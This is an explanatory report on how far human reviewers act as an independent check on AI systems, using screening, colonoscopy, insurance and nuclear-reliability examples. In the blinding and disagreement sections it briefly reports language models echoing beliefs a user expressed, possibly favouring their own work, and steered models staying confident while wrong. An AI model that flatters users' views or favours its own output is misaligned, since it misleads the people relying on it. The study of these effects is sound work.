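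The ways of using AI differ in which kinds of dependence they add to the difficulty that people and software share from the start.

| Use of AI | What the reader knows before judging | Added dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | Nothing about the AI's result | None at the first judgement; the panel may anchor on the AI's result |
| Safety net | Nothing, until the AI disputes a normal reading | Little on cancers the AI misses, unless readers relax because the alert exists |
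| Triage | Often the AI's risk group | A cancer with a low score gets fewer readers, and perhaps less attention |
| Visible aid | The AI's marks or score | Wrong marks and missing marks can both influence the reader |

Triage is the only arrangement in the table that reduces human reading of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the AI scores a cancer as low risk, one person examines it instead of the two in standard double reading, and that person may know the score. In the British trial, about 57% of readers missed a typical cancer that the software had also missed. A second reader would have caught some of the cancers that the software and the first reader both missed, but fewer than if errors were independent.

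Nevertheless, triage may be worthwhile if the AI misses few cancers and the programme uses the saved time for women at higher risk. MASAI supports that choice for the software and radiologists it tested. But it can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks, because both were used for every woman in the AI group. To separate them, a trial would need a third group in which the AI sorted the mammograms but the radiologists read them without seeing its results.

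## How expert judgement drifts towards the AI over time

A trial such as MASAI shows how well readers and an AI system perform together during the trial, but it can't show whether the readers will be as useful a check after five years with the same software. An organisation that measures its reviewers' unaided miss rate just before introducing an AI has a similar problem, because the figure describes people who had not yet worked with it.

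Four processes can make that figure out of date. Reviewers may learn the AI's patterns, including its mistakes. They may lose skills they no longer practise. New staff may train with the AI from their first day and never acquire those skills. And the organisation may later use decisions that the AI influenced as the reference answers for judging its people and its next AI. Hiding the AI's answer prevents anchoring on the current case, but it doesn't undo what the reviewer learned from earlier cases.

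### Keeping an AI's mistakes after it has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop seeing its answers. Participants looked at squares filled with dark and light cells, which the researchers described as tissue samples, and used the more common colour to decide whether each patient had an invented disease. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

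In one experiment, 100 people judged 60 samples with an AI's labels, and 99 people judged the same samples without them. Everyone then judged 25 more samples with no AI. On the kind of sample that the AI had always got wrong, people who had used the AI were wrong 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. If reviewers in the earlier drafting example changed by the same amount, they would miss 36 of the AI's 200 errors instead of 10, even without seeing its answers on those drafts.

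The effect was stronger in another experiment, where 197 people worked both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI erred on 37% of these samples while using it and 33% afterwards without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who started without the AI erred on 7%, but this rose to 37% when they began using it, so successful practice beforehand did not protect them. In this experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

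Former users seem to have learned a slightly wrong rule. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that these people may instead have been slow to start paying attention again, but a lapse in attention should also have caused errors on samples with the proportions reversed (60% dark and 40% light), which were about as difficult. The same people got only 1–2% of those wrong. They also applied the AI's pattern to samples it had never labelled. When the two colours were exactly equal, former users chose the answer that matched the AI's bias 74% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it.

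In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the experiment but first warned some participants that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When the 243 participants later worked without the AI, error rates were 24% for unwarned users, 15% for warned users and 6% for people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, because only the unwarned users did significantly worse than the people who had never used the AI. But the difference between warned and unwarned users was not significant. Their previous experiment, with 198 people, supports the conclusion better, with later error rates of about 14% for warned users and 28% for unwarned users.

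All of these experiments come from one research group, and the online sessions in the 2026 paper lasted about 14 minutes. Nobody tested the participants a day or a month later, and none had professional experience to draw on. The AI's mistakes also followed a simple pattern, and users would have no pattern to learn if an AI's errors were random. Evidence from professionals is thin, although Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions seemed to pick up its criteria unintentionally.

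### Feedback between people and models

An AI's systematic errors often come from people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced one such error from people to a model and back to people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers classified sets as "sad" 65% of the time.

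A new group then judged 300 sets, answering each one before seeing the model's answer. Before they started working with the model, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers averaged 56.3% "sad" and reached 61.4% in the last block. They could not have been copying the model's answer to each set, because they hadn't seen it yet.

People who saw another person's answers instead of the model's showed no such drift. When the researchers presented the model as a human partner, the figure reached only 55.3% in the last block. The influence therefore depended both on the model's answers, which were more biased than a person's, and on participants knowing that the answers came from an AI.

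The model exaggerated the original bias because the human answers it was trained on were so noisy. Only 63% were correct, and a model that can learn little from the images can improve its score by favouring the more common answer. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every image as "sad". A model trained on consistent expert decisions should therefore exaggerate a small bias much less than one trained on hurried or conflicting decisions.

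This experiment ran the loop once, from people to a model to other people. It didn't train a new model on the answers of the people the first model had influenced, so it doesn't show whether the bias keeps growing. Participants also didn't learn the right answers, which might have corrected their bias.

In a further experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead did not change their choices.

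### Losing skill, or never acquiring it

A reviewer can also become a weaker check without learning any of the AI's mistakes. In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for polyps, some of which can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspected polyps on the live video. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 polyps, and the doctor confirms all of these and finds 70% of the other ten unaided. Together they find 97. If the doctor's unaided detection rate falls to 55%, the total falls to 95 or 96. The clinic's results barely change, but the doctor now misses 45% of the polyps that the software misses, up from 30%.

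The best-known evidence of such a decline is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced detection software. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

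That is a large drop for three months, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so differences between patients, seasonal variation or some other change at the centres could explain part of it. The review describes the result as an early signal, and no other direct evidence of lost skill met the review's criteria.

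A Norwegian trial published in June did not find a lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used detection software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

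| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after the software. But the estimates are imprecise, and for the experienced doctors the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they had little reason to lose skill.

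Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that could reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when they did their unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its software, but most reviewers, like the Polish doctors, are still using the AI, and they use it every week.

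Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without the software did not decline after it was introduced. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster, and those with low rates did not change significantly. But the ordinary experience doctors gained over three years could have hidden a loss of skill.

These studies measured how often doctors found polyps, but not whether they missed the same ones as the software. Both matter for a safety argument. If a reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 20% on every kind of error, twice as many errors escape, even though the coincident-failure ratio stays at 1. If the decline is worst on the cases the AI handles badly, the ratio rises too. The researchers could have distinguished these two possibilities by running the software during the unaided colonoscopies without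 showing its marks to the doctor.

Even less is known about people who learn their job with an AI from the start. The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Three of them did no more than 25 after the software was removed, and the group's final phase came on average about 17 months after its first. They would normally have improved in that time, and this improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

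Good results with AI can't replace a test without it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of 33 colonoscopies with AI but only 27.2% of 81 without it. A supervisor who saw only the first figure would badly overestimate how well they could work without AI. If a trainee has always worked with AI, there is also no earlier unaided performance to compare with, so a before-and-after study can't detect what they failed to learn. Detecting that would require a comparison with trainees who learned without AI.

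### When AI-influenced decisions become the answer key

To find out how many mistakes an AI or a reviewer makes, an organisation needs correct answers to compare with. The cheapest source is its own past decisions. If reviewers made those decisions with the AI's help, the comparison can hide the most important errors, which are those the AI and the reviewers share.

Suppose an AI recommends whether an insurer should pay or refuse each of 10,000 claims, and 200 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of these and accept the other 140, along with all the correct recommendations. The insurer then measures the AI's accuracy against these final decisions. Only the 60 corrected mistakes count as errors, so the AI appears to be wrong on 0.6% of claims instead of 2%.

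The records include only the AI errors that the reviewers corrected, so the insurer would calculate that the reviewers miss none, when they actually miss 70%.

Suppose the insurer tests a better AI on the same claims. The new AI decides all of the 200 correctly but makes 50 mistakes on other claims. Under the answer key, it is counted as wrong on 190 claims, which are those 50 plus the 140 where it is right and the recorded decision is wrong.

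| | Actual errors in 10,000 claims | Errors according to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 200 | 60 |
| New AI | 50 | 190 |

The better system seems about three times as bad as the one it would replace. A new reviewer who spotted the 140 mistakes would also get a poor score, and might learn to stop objecting. If the insurer trains its next model on these decisions, it will teach the model the same mistakes.

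The distortion appears on a small scale in the faces experiment, although the wrong answers there came from people working without an AI. On new sets of faces, the model trained on human answers agreed with such answers 69% of the time but was right 66% of the time. Glickman and Sharot could measure both rates because they had constructed the sets and knew which were more sad. An insurer has no equivalent record of which claims it should have paid.

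*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a real case of a faulty answer key, in an American system for choosing patients who need extra care. Its developers had used past spending on patients to measure how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs, even though it was accurate by its developers' standard. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the system's scores with a more direct measure of illness for 49,618 patients. In their simulation, replacing spending with that measure raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The fault came from unequal spending rather than AI-influenced decisions, but a test against either kind of faulty key would miss the error in the same way.

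Evidence from outside the organisation can help if it doesn't depend on the original decision. Interval cancers provide such evidence for breast screening. But outside evidence often reveals mainly one kind of mistake. Customers may appeal when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, but they are unlikely to complain when it wrongly pays one. To find both kinds of mistake, the insurer would have to reinvestigate a random sample of claims, including those on which the AI and the reviewer agreed, using evidence that neither had seen.

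### Learning from a better judge

People who learn from an AI that is usually right will agree with it more often because they make fewer mistakes, so growing agreement isn't necessarily a bad sign. A Go player who adopts moves from a stronger program can test them in games, where the rules decide who wins, but claims reviewers rarely get such clear results.

Glickman and Sharot produced both kinds of learning in the same task. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, again before seeing an algorithm's estimate. After working with an accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. When the algorithm overestimated by about 25 points on average, people's estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers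 measured equal influence from both.

People's errors moved towards the biased algorithm's but stayed about the same size on average (15.0 points before and 14.7 with it), so an employer who tracked only their accuracy would not have noticed the shift.

The insurance example shows how similar the two kinds of learning can look. Suppose reviewers judge the 10,000 claims without seeing the AI's recommendations, once when the insurer introduces the AI and again some years later. In both later scenarios in the table, they have halved their errors on the claims the AI gets right. In one scenario they have also halved their errors on the claims it gets wrong, while in the other they have picked up some of its mistakes.

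| | At the start | Later, having learned only what is right | Later, having also learned the AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' errors on the 9,800 claims the AI gets right | 980 | 490 | 490 |
| Reviewers' errors on the 200 claims the AI gets wrong | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Reviewers' accuracy | 90.0% | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Agreement with the AI | 88.4% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

Accuracy and agreement are almost the same in the two later scenarios, and both have improved since the start. But the reviewers miss 5% of the AI's errors in one scenario and 40% in the other. This difference appears only in the second row of figures, which the insurer can't fill in from an answer key that the AI has influenced.

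Even that row needs a comparison group, because reviewers might get worse on the AI's errors if the claims have become harder or a new law has confused everyone. If similar reviewers who never used the AI have not changed, the AI is the more likely cause. Ambiguous cases also help identify the cause, as in the tissue experiments, because a growing preference for the AI's side can't come from learning the truth when the evidence supports either answer equally.

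The studies described here each supply only part of this evidence. The tissue experiments used cases with known answers and included people who had never used the AI, but lasted only minutes. The colonoscopy studies followed professionals for months or years, but did not record which polyps the software would have missed. A study that combined these strengths would test professionals without the AI repeatedly over several years, using cases with independently established answers, including some that the AI gets wrong. It would also follow people who trained with the AI from the start and people who never used it.

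Such a study will become harder to run as AI spreads, because fewer people will have worked without it. An organisation about to introduce an AI can still test its reviewers first and store a set of cases whose answers the AI has not influenced. It won't be able to collect that baseline once everyone has used the system for a few years.

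## Blinding, judging first and other ways to restore independence

In the insurance example, reviewers who could see the AI's recommendations accepted 140 of its 200 wrong ones. Suppose the insurer now hides the recommendations until the reviewers have decided, and they get 50 of those 200 claims wrong. They err on 10% of the other claims, so if their errors were independent of the AI's, they would get 20 of the 200 wrong. Hiding the recommendations therefore prevents 90 errors but leaves 30 more than there would be if the errors were independent. Those 30 come from hard claims, false beliefs and misleading documents that affect both the reviewers and the AI, and hiding the recommendations doesn't change any of these.

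Blinding also deprives reviewers of the AI's help. On the 9,800 claims that the AI gets right, reviewers working alone make 980 mistakes, and seeing the AI's recommendation would have prevented most of them.

Other remedies work on other routes to dependence, and most of them block only one.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding, then comparison | The AI's influence on the reviewer | Shared difficulty, misconceptions and inputs |
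| Independent-first review | Influence on the first answer | The same, plus influence on the final answer |
| Staged disclosure | Influence at each stage, and the AI's selection of evidence if the reviewer starts from the originals | Shared difficulty, misconceptions and inputs |
| Cognitive forcing, warnings, changed messages | Some of the AI's influence | The rest of that influence, and everything else |
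| Separate sources of evidence | Shared inputs and the AI's selection of evidence | Influence, if the reviewer also sees the AI's answer |
| Reviewers with different training | Some shared difficulty and misconceptions | Shared inputs and influence |

### Working separately, then comparing

With full blinding, the reviewer and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and someone compares the answers afterwards. In an evidence-review project in Glasgow, people appraise the research first, an AI appraises it separately, and the team then compares the results, so the AI's verdict can't sway the human appraisal. But if both appraisals rely on the same published paper, a result misreported there could mislead both.

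Blinding fails if the reviewer can guess the AI's view. If the AI sorts the queue by risk, for example, each case's position shows how risky the AI thinks it is. The AI should not see the reviewer's notes either, because language models often agree with beliefs that a user has expressed. If the AI repeats the reviewer's mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation.

When a question has many possible answers, comparing the reviewer's answer with the AI's can catch errors the reviewer would have missed alone. Suppose the correct payment on a claim is £4,000, the AI calculates £4,200 and the reviewer calculates £3,900. Both are wrong, but their answers differ, so the insurer knows to look again. On a yes-or-no question, comparison can't reveal that both are wrong, because two wrong answers always match.

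The main drawback of blinding is the extra labour, because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of checking a finished answer. Worledge and colleagues found that law students with an AI assistant were 25.9% faster and slightly more accurate than students without one. A court that blinded its reviewers would give up both advantages, although it could recover some of the accuracy by comparing their answers with the assistant's.

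### Recording a judgement first

In independent-first review, people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version for accountants who use a language model. The accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before seeing the model's output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes accountants anchor on a wrong first answer of their own.

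Some laboratory evidence supports looking first. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Kunar in which people searched mammograms for cancers with the help of CAD marks. Participants missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first look than when they appeared with the image. Part of the benefit may come from looking twice.

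Answering first does not make a reviewer's final answer independent of the AI's. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a language model persuaded many people to abandon answers they had already given. The recorded first answer is still valuable because later events can't change it. If the insurer compares that answer with the AI's and investigates every mismatch, it keeps most of the benefit of blinding even when reviewers change their minds. Checking only final answers would miss the errors that reviewers caught and then accepted.

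A busy reviewer can also easily defeat the procedure by typing "approve" on every claim to make the AI's recommendation appear. Asking reviewers for their main evidence as well as their conclusion makes this harder, but adds time to every case.

Forensic scientists have developed a finer-grained version of this idea called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner documents the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise, the examiner might "find" features in a smudged print because the suspect's print has them. Information irrelevant to the comparison, such as a confession, stays hidden.

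An insurer could stage a claim in the same way. The reviewer reads the original documents and records the date of the accident and the cost of the repair. She then sees the facts that the AI extracted, and finally its recommendation. If the AI has misread the date, she finds out before she sees the recommendation. The record also shows at which stage she changed her mind, which a single before-and-after comparison can't do. A reviewer who starts from the AI's summary instead of the documents is still limited to what the AI selected. Each stage interrupts the work, so the procedure suits a few consequential decisions better than thousands of routine ones.

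### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means making people think at the moment of decision, for example by requiring a judgement before advice appears. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to advice from AI. In the study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

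Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others worked under one of three forcing designs: they had to answer first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
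|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People without AI did no worse on the meals the AI got wrong than on the others, so the fall from 49% to 8% came from the AI's influence rather than from shared difficulty. Forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss. Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestion 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it.

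The last row suggests a drawback that the overall average hides. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong but seems to have lowered it by about 5 where the AI was right. The two effects roughly cancelled out because this AI was wrong so often. If people responded the same way to the insurer's AI, forcing would catch about 38 more of its 200 errors but add about 490 mistakes on the other 9,800 claims. The 5-point loss is a rough figure that Buçinca and colleagues did not test, but even a one-point loss would mean 98 extra mistakes. Forcing therefore makes most sense where a missed error does much more harm than a needless objection.

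The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the study is not evidence that judging first reduces reliance more than a simple delay does. But a thirty-second delay on each of 10,000 claims adds up to 83 hours, and only the design that required an answer first produces an independent judgement that the insurer can compare with the AI's.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an organisation that chose its interface by asking users might choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and the best replacement, only those people improved significantly on meals the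 AI got wrong. On the choice of what to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. GPT-4o wrote a plan and a draft for each of five office writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. The 214 participants read the plan and the draft and rated whether they were ready to use. One group then answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

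Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group given those questions accepted significantly fewer flawed drafts than the "what if" group, but it did not differ significantly from the group that answered no questions, which is the comparison an organisation would care about. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of judging a draft correctly compared with the group without questions. That analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and shows flawed drafts as easier to judge than sound ones, while the raw figures show the opposite. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements. If so, the second analysis would support their conclusion. As published, the study does not show that either kind of question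 is better than none.

The design also differs from the 2021 experiment in ways that could weaken it. Participants had seen and rated the whole plan before the questions appeared, so the AI's answer had already influenced them. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions. The questions went through the plan step by step, so they gave participants little help in noticing a missing step.

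The questions did not measurably increase participants' mental workload, though one of the 12 interviewees complained that the "what if" version "interrupted my thought process". Participants who got both sets of questions rated them the most helpful, but judged the drafts no better than other participants did.

### Warnings and changed messages

A warning is the easiest remedy, and Kunar and Watson tested how strong it has to be. They trained people without medical experience to find cancers in mammograms. The cancers were real, but the researchers had inserted them into images of healthy breasts. Red boxes marked 60% of the cancers correctly. Another 20% had a box in the wrong place, and the rest had no box. Each of the three experiments had 40 participants, half of whom read about the benefits of the boxes while the other half read a warning.

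In the first experiment, a warning that the boxes could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference. In the second, one group read that the boxes were often incorrect and should be ignored. This group missed fewer cancers than the other group when the box was in the wrong place, and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image. They still found as many of the correctly marked cancers.

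The warning reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Learning to distrust the software's boxes didn't help readers find cancers that had no box.

Half of the images in the second experiment contained a cancer. When Kunar and Watson lowered the share to 10% in the third, the strong warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses of any kind. In real screening the share is below 1%, so there is little reason to expect a warning to prevent missed cancers there. Both groups also received a message, one favourable and one unfavourable, so part of the difference may come from the praise rather than the warning. People who had been told to ignore the boxes failed to do so. Vicente and Matute's warnings about biased AI likewise reduced but did not remove its lasting effect on people.

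Kunar and Watson suspected that the boxes were hard to ignore because they catch the eye. If so, a written message next to the image might have less influence. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 152 students. Each student searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images.

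| Message on flagged images | Message on other images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancer Present" | None | Fewest cancers missed overall |
| "Cancer Likely" | None | More missed; people missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | More missed |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | More missed |

Across the four experiments, students missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them and raised more false alarms on healthy images that it had flagged, so written messages still influence people. None of the students saw marks on the image, so the results can't show whether messages influence people less than marks do.

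The clearest lesson is to leave unflagged images without a message. The gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider when every image carried a message, probably because "Cancer Absent" gives the reader a reason to stop looking. Omitting that message takes no extra work and did not increase false alarms. The effect of wording is harder to interpret. "Cancer Present" swayed people more than "Cancer Likely", yet of the four designs, the one with the fewest misses used "Cancer Present". Patterson and Kunar could not explain why people missed so many flagged cancers in the second experiment.

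### Different evidence and different reviewers

All of the remedies so far leave the insurer with the 50 claims that its reviewers would get wrong even without the AI's influence. Suppose 20 of these involve a false repair invoice. Careful, blinded reading won't expose a convincing false invoice, but a call to the garage might. If calls expose nine in ten false invoices, they catch 18 of the 20. At five minutes a call, checking all 10,000 claims would take more than 800 hours, so the insurer would probably call only about large claims or invoices from garages it doesn't know.

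The other 30 claims need a reviewer who finds different things difficult. Ghanem lists six things that two automated checkers can share, including the data they learned from, their tools and what they check against. Buying a second model from another company changes only some of these, because both companies usually train on much the same public text. Likewise, a reviewer from another department who learned the job from the same manual may have the same misconceptions. Someone who used to repair cars might notice that a part on the invoice doesn't fit the vehicle.

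*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives some evidence on which pairs work best. A scoping review maps the research on a topic, and the team first has to decide which records are relevant. Two human workflows together found 98.1% of the relevant records. A human workflow combined with a language model could match this, but left the team more irrelevant records to read. In the Swedish mammography study, by contrast, one radiologist and an AI system found more cancers than two radiologists. Neither result carries over to another task, so an organisation has to test the candidate pairs on its own cases.

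Checkers should be tested on the AI's past errors, not just on general accuracy. In the scoping review, repeated runs of the same language model kept different sets of records, although the totals were similar. Two runs of one model may therefore disagree often enough to look like two independent checkers, even though they share everything on Ghanem's list.

### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

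Blinding and judging first are useful only if disagreements are then handled sensibly. Working alone, the insurer's reviewers disagree with the AI on 1,130 claims. The reviewers are right on 150 of these and the AI on 980. The table shows the results of four rules for handling these disagreements. In the third row, reviewers adopt the AI's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. In the fourth, a third person settles every disagreement and is right 90% of the time.

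| Who decides | AI's errors that remain | Reviewers' own errors that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The reviewer, without seeing the AI's answer | 50 | 980 | 1,030 |
| The reviewer, after seeing the AI's answer | 140 | 98 | 238 |
| A third person | 65 | 98 | 163 |

In the third row, reviewers who see the AI's answer switch from wrong to right on 882 claims and from right to wrong on 90. Helpful switches outnumber harmful ones by almost ten to one, but the 90 harmful switches are 60% of the cases in which reviewers had caught an AI error. An insurer should therefore report both the share of their own errors that reviewers correct and the share of their correct objections that they abandon, because a single net figure would hide the second.

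A third person does better in this example, but the extra review takes time. In *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025), experts sorting statements in medical interviews into categories settled 44 doubtful cases in about 45 minutes. At that speed, 1,130 claims would take about 19 hours, and an insurance claim probably takes longer to judge than a line of dialogue. The experts were given those cases because a model was unsure or the category was rare, not because a person and a model had disagreed. They also saw a language model's suggestion for each case, so their decisions were not independent of AI.

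The third person has the same incentive to defer as any other reviewer, because the AI is right in 87% of the disagreements. One precaution is to show the third person the two answers without saying which came from the AI. Ghanem suggests hiding authorship this way to test whether AI models favour their own work. It would also prevent a panel from discounting a warning because only an AI gave it.

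The insurer might instead ask the two sides to discuss the case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes an experiment in which one person and two language models judged a debate and then deliberated. The researchers had steered one model towards sound answers and the other towards wrong ones. As they deliberated, both kinds of model switched to the wrong answer more often than to the right one. The misled models stayed more than 84% confident while answering correctly less than a third of the time, whereas people's confidence rose with their accuracy. If the insurer let the more confident side win, it would therefore often side with a model that was wrong.

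No rule for settling disagreements can catch the 50 claims on which the reviewers and the AI made the same mistake, because those claims never reach the third person. They are among the 8,870 claims on which both agreed. If the insurer reinvestigated a random sample of 500 of those, it would expect to find about three of the 50.

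## Putting a number on human review in a safety argument

Even when the insurer's reviewers can't see the AI's recommendations, they make the wrong decision on 50 of the 200 claims that the AI gets wrong, compared with an expected 20 if their errors were independent of the AI's. The credit for human review in a safety argument, meaning the reduction in estimated risk attributed to that layer, has to account for this gap. Nuclear risk analysts have faced a similar problem for decades, because many of the accidents they study happen only if two human actions fail, one after the other.

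### Five levels of dependence

Analysts usually rate the dependence between two human actions on a scale from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983. An analyst starts with k, the probability that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first, then chooses one of five levels of dependence based on how closely the two actions are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula that converts k into the probability that the second action fails once the first has failed.

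For an AI and its reviewer, k is the reviewer's unaided miss rate. The table applies the formulas to the drafting example, with an AI error rate of 2% and k = 0.1.

| Level of dependence | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate on AI errors | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0.20% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 0.29% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 0.46% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 1.1% |
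| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine the five formulas into one:

miss rate on AI errors = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0% at the zero level, 5% at low, 14.3% at moderate, 50% at high and 100% at complete. The formula gives the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer misses if a fraction a of them come from a cause that always makes the reviewer miss them too, and the reviewer misses the rest at the unaided rate. In the earlier example, faulty source documents caused about 20% of the AI's errors, so a was 20% and the reviewer missed 28% of all the errors instead of 10%.

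The formula also implies a limit on how much a better reviewer can help. If training cut k from 10% to 1%, the escape rate would fall tenfold under independence, but only from 0.46% to 0.30% at moderate dependence.

This scale applies to an AI and its reviewer only by analogy. Swain and Guttmann wrote about people pressing buttons and turning switches, and the closeness of two actions in time or place is a poor guide to whether a person and a language model share a misconception. The formula can still describe measured results. For readers working without prompts in the British CAD trial, it gives a degree of dependence of 43%. For the committees in the study by Shi and colleagues, it gives 41% when they worked alone and 67% when they saw the model's candidate answers. Both studies used unusually hard cases, so everyday work may show less dependence. But an analyst who had assumed the low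 level, 5%, would have been far too optimistic in either study.

### The evidence behind the levels

In a July 2026 conference paper, Yang and Park report that nobody documented a technical basis for the values 5%, 14.3% and 50%. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

To estimate the degree of dependence from data, Yang and Park rearrange the formula:

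a = 100 × (m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

Here a is a percentage, w is the number of times the first action failed, and m is the number of those times that the second action also failed. If an AI makes 60 errors and a reviewer with an unaided miss rate of 10% misses 15 of them, a is 100 × (15 − 6) / (60 × 0.9), or about 17%, which is slightly above the moderate level.

The paper's own data are too few to replace the old values. The study used students on a simplified reactor simulator because professional operators rarely made errors on it. The paper gives eight example pairs of actions, each with 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. The estimates range from 20% to 100%. One of the 100% figures comes from a single student who failed both actions, and one joint failure in one attempt is compatible with almost any true rate above 2.5%. Because all eight pairs had at least one joint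 failure, the list includes no examples without dependence.

Yang and Park also could not measure k, so they took a value of 0.001 from another method. That value is probably too low for these students, who failed the first action in 6% to 33% of trials. Setting k too low makes the actions look more dependent than they are. For one pair of actions, raising k to 0.1 would reduce the estimated dependence from 25% to 17%. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and list the assumed k among its limitations.

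THERP's scale also ignores negative dependence and can contradict the laws of probability, according to *Human Failure Event Dependence*, a 2016 conference abstract from Idaho National Laboratory. For example, suppose reviewers working alone get 10% of cases wrong and the AI gets 20% wrong. Even if all the reviewers' mistakes fell on cases the AI also got wrong, they would miss only 50% of the AI's errors, but THERP's high dependence level gives 55%.

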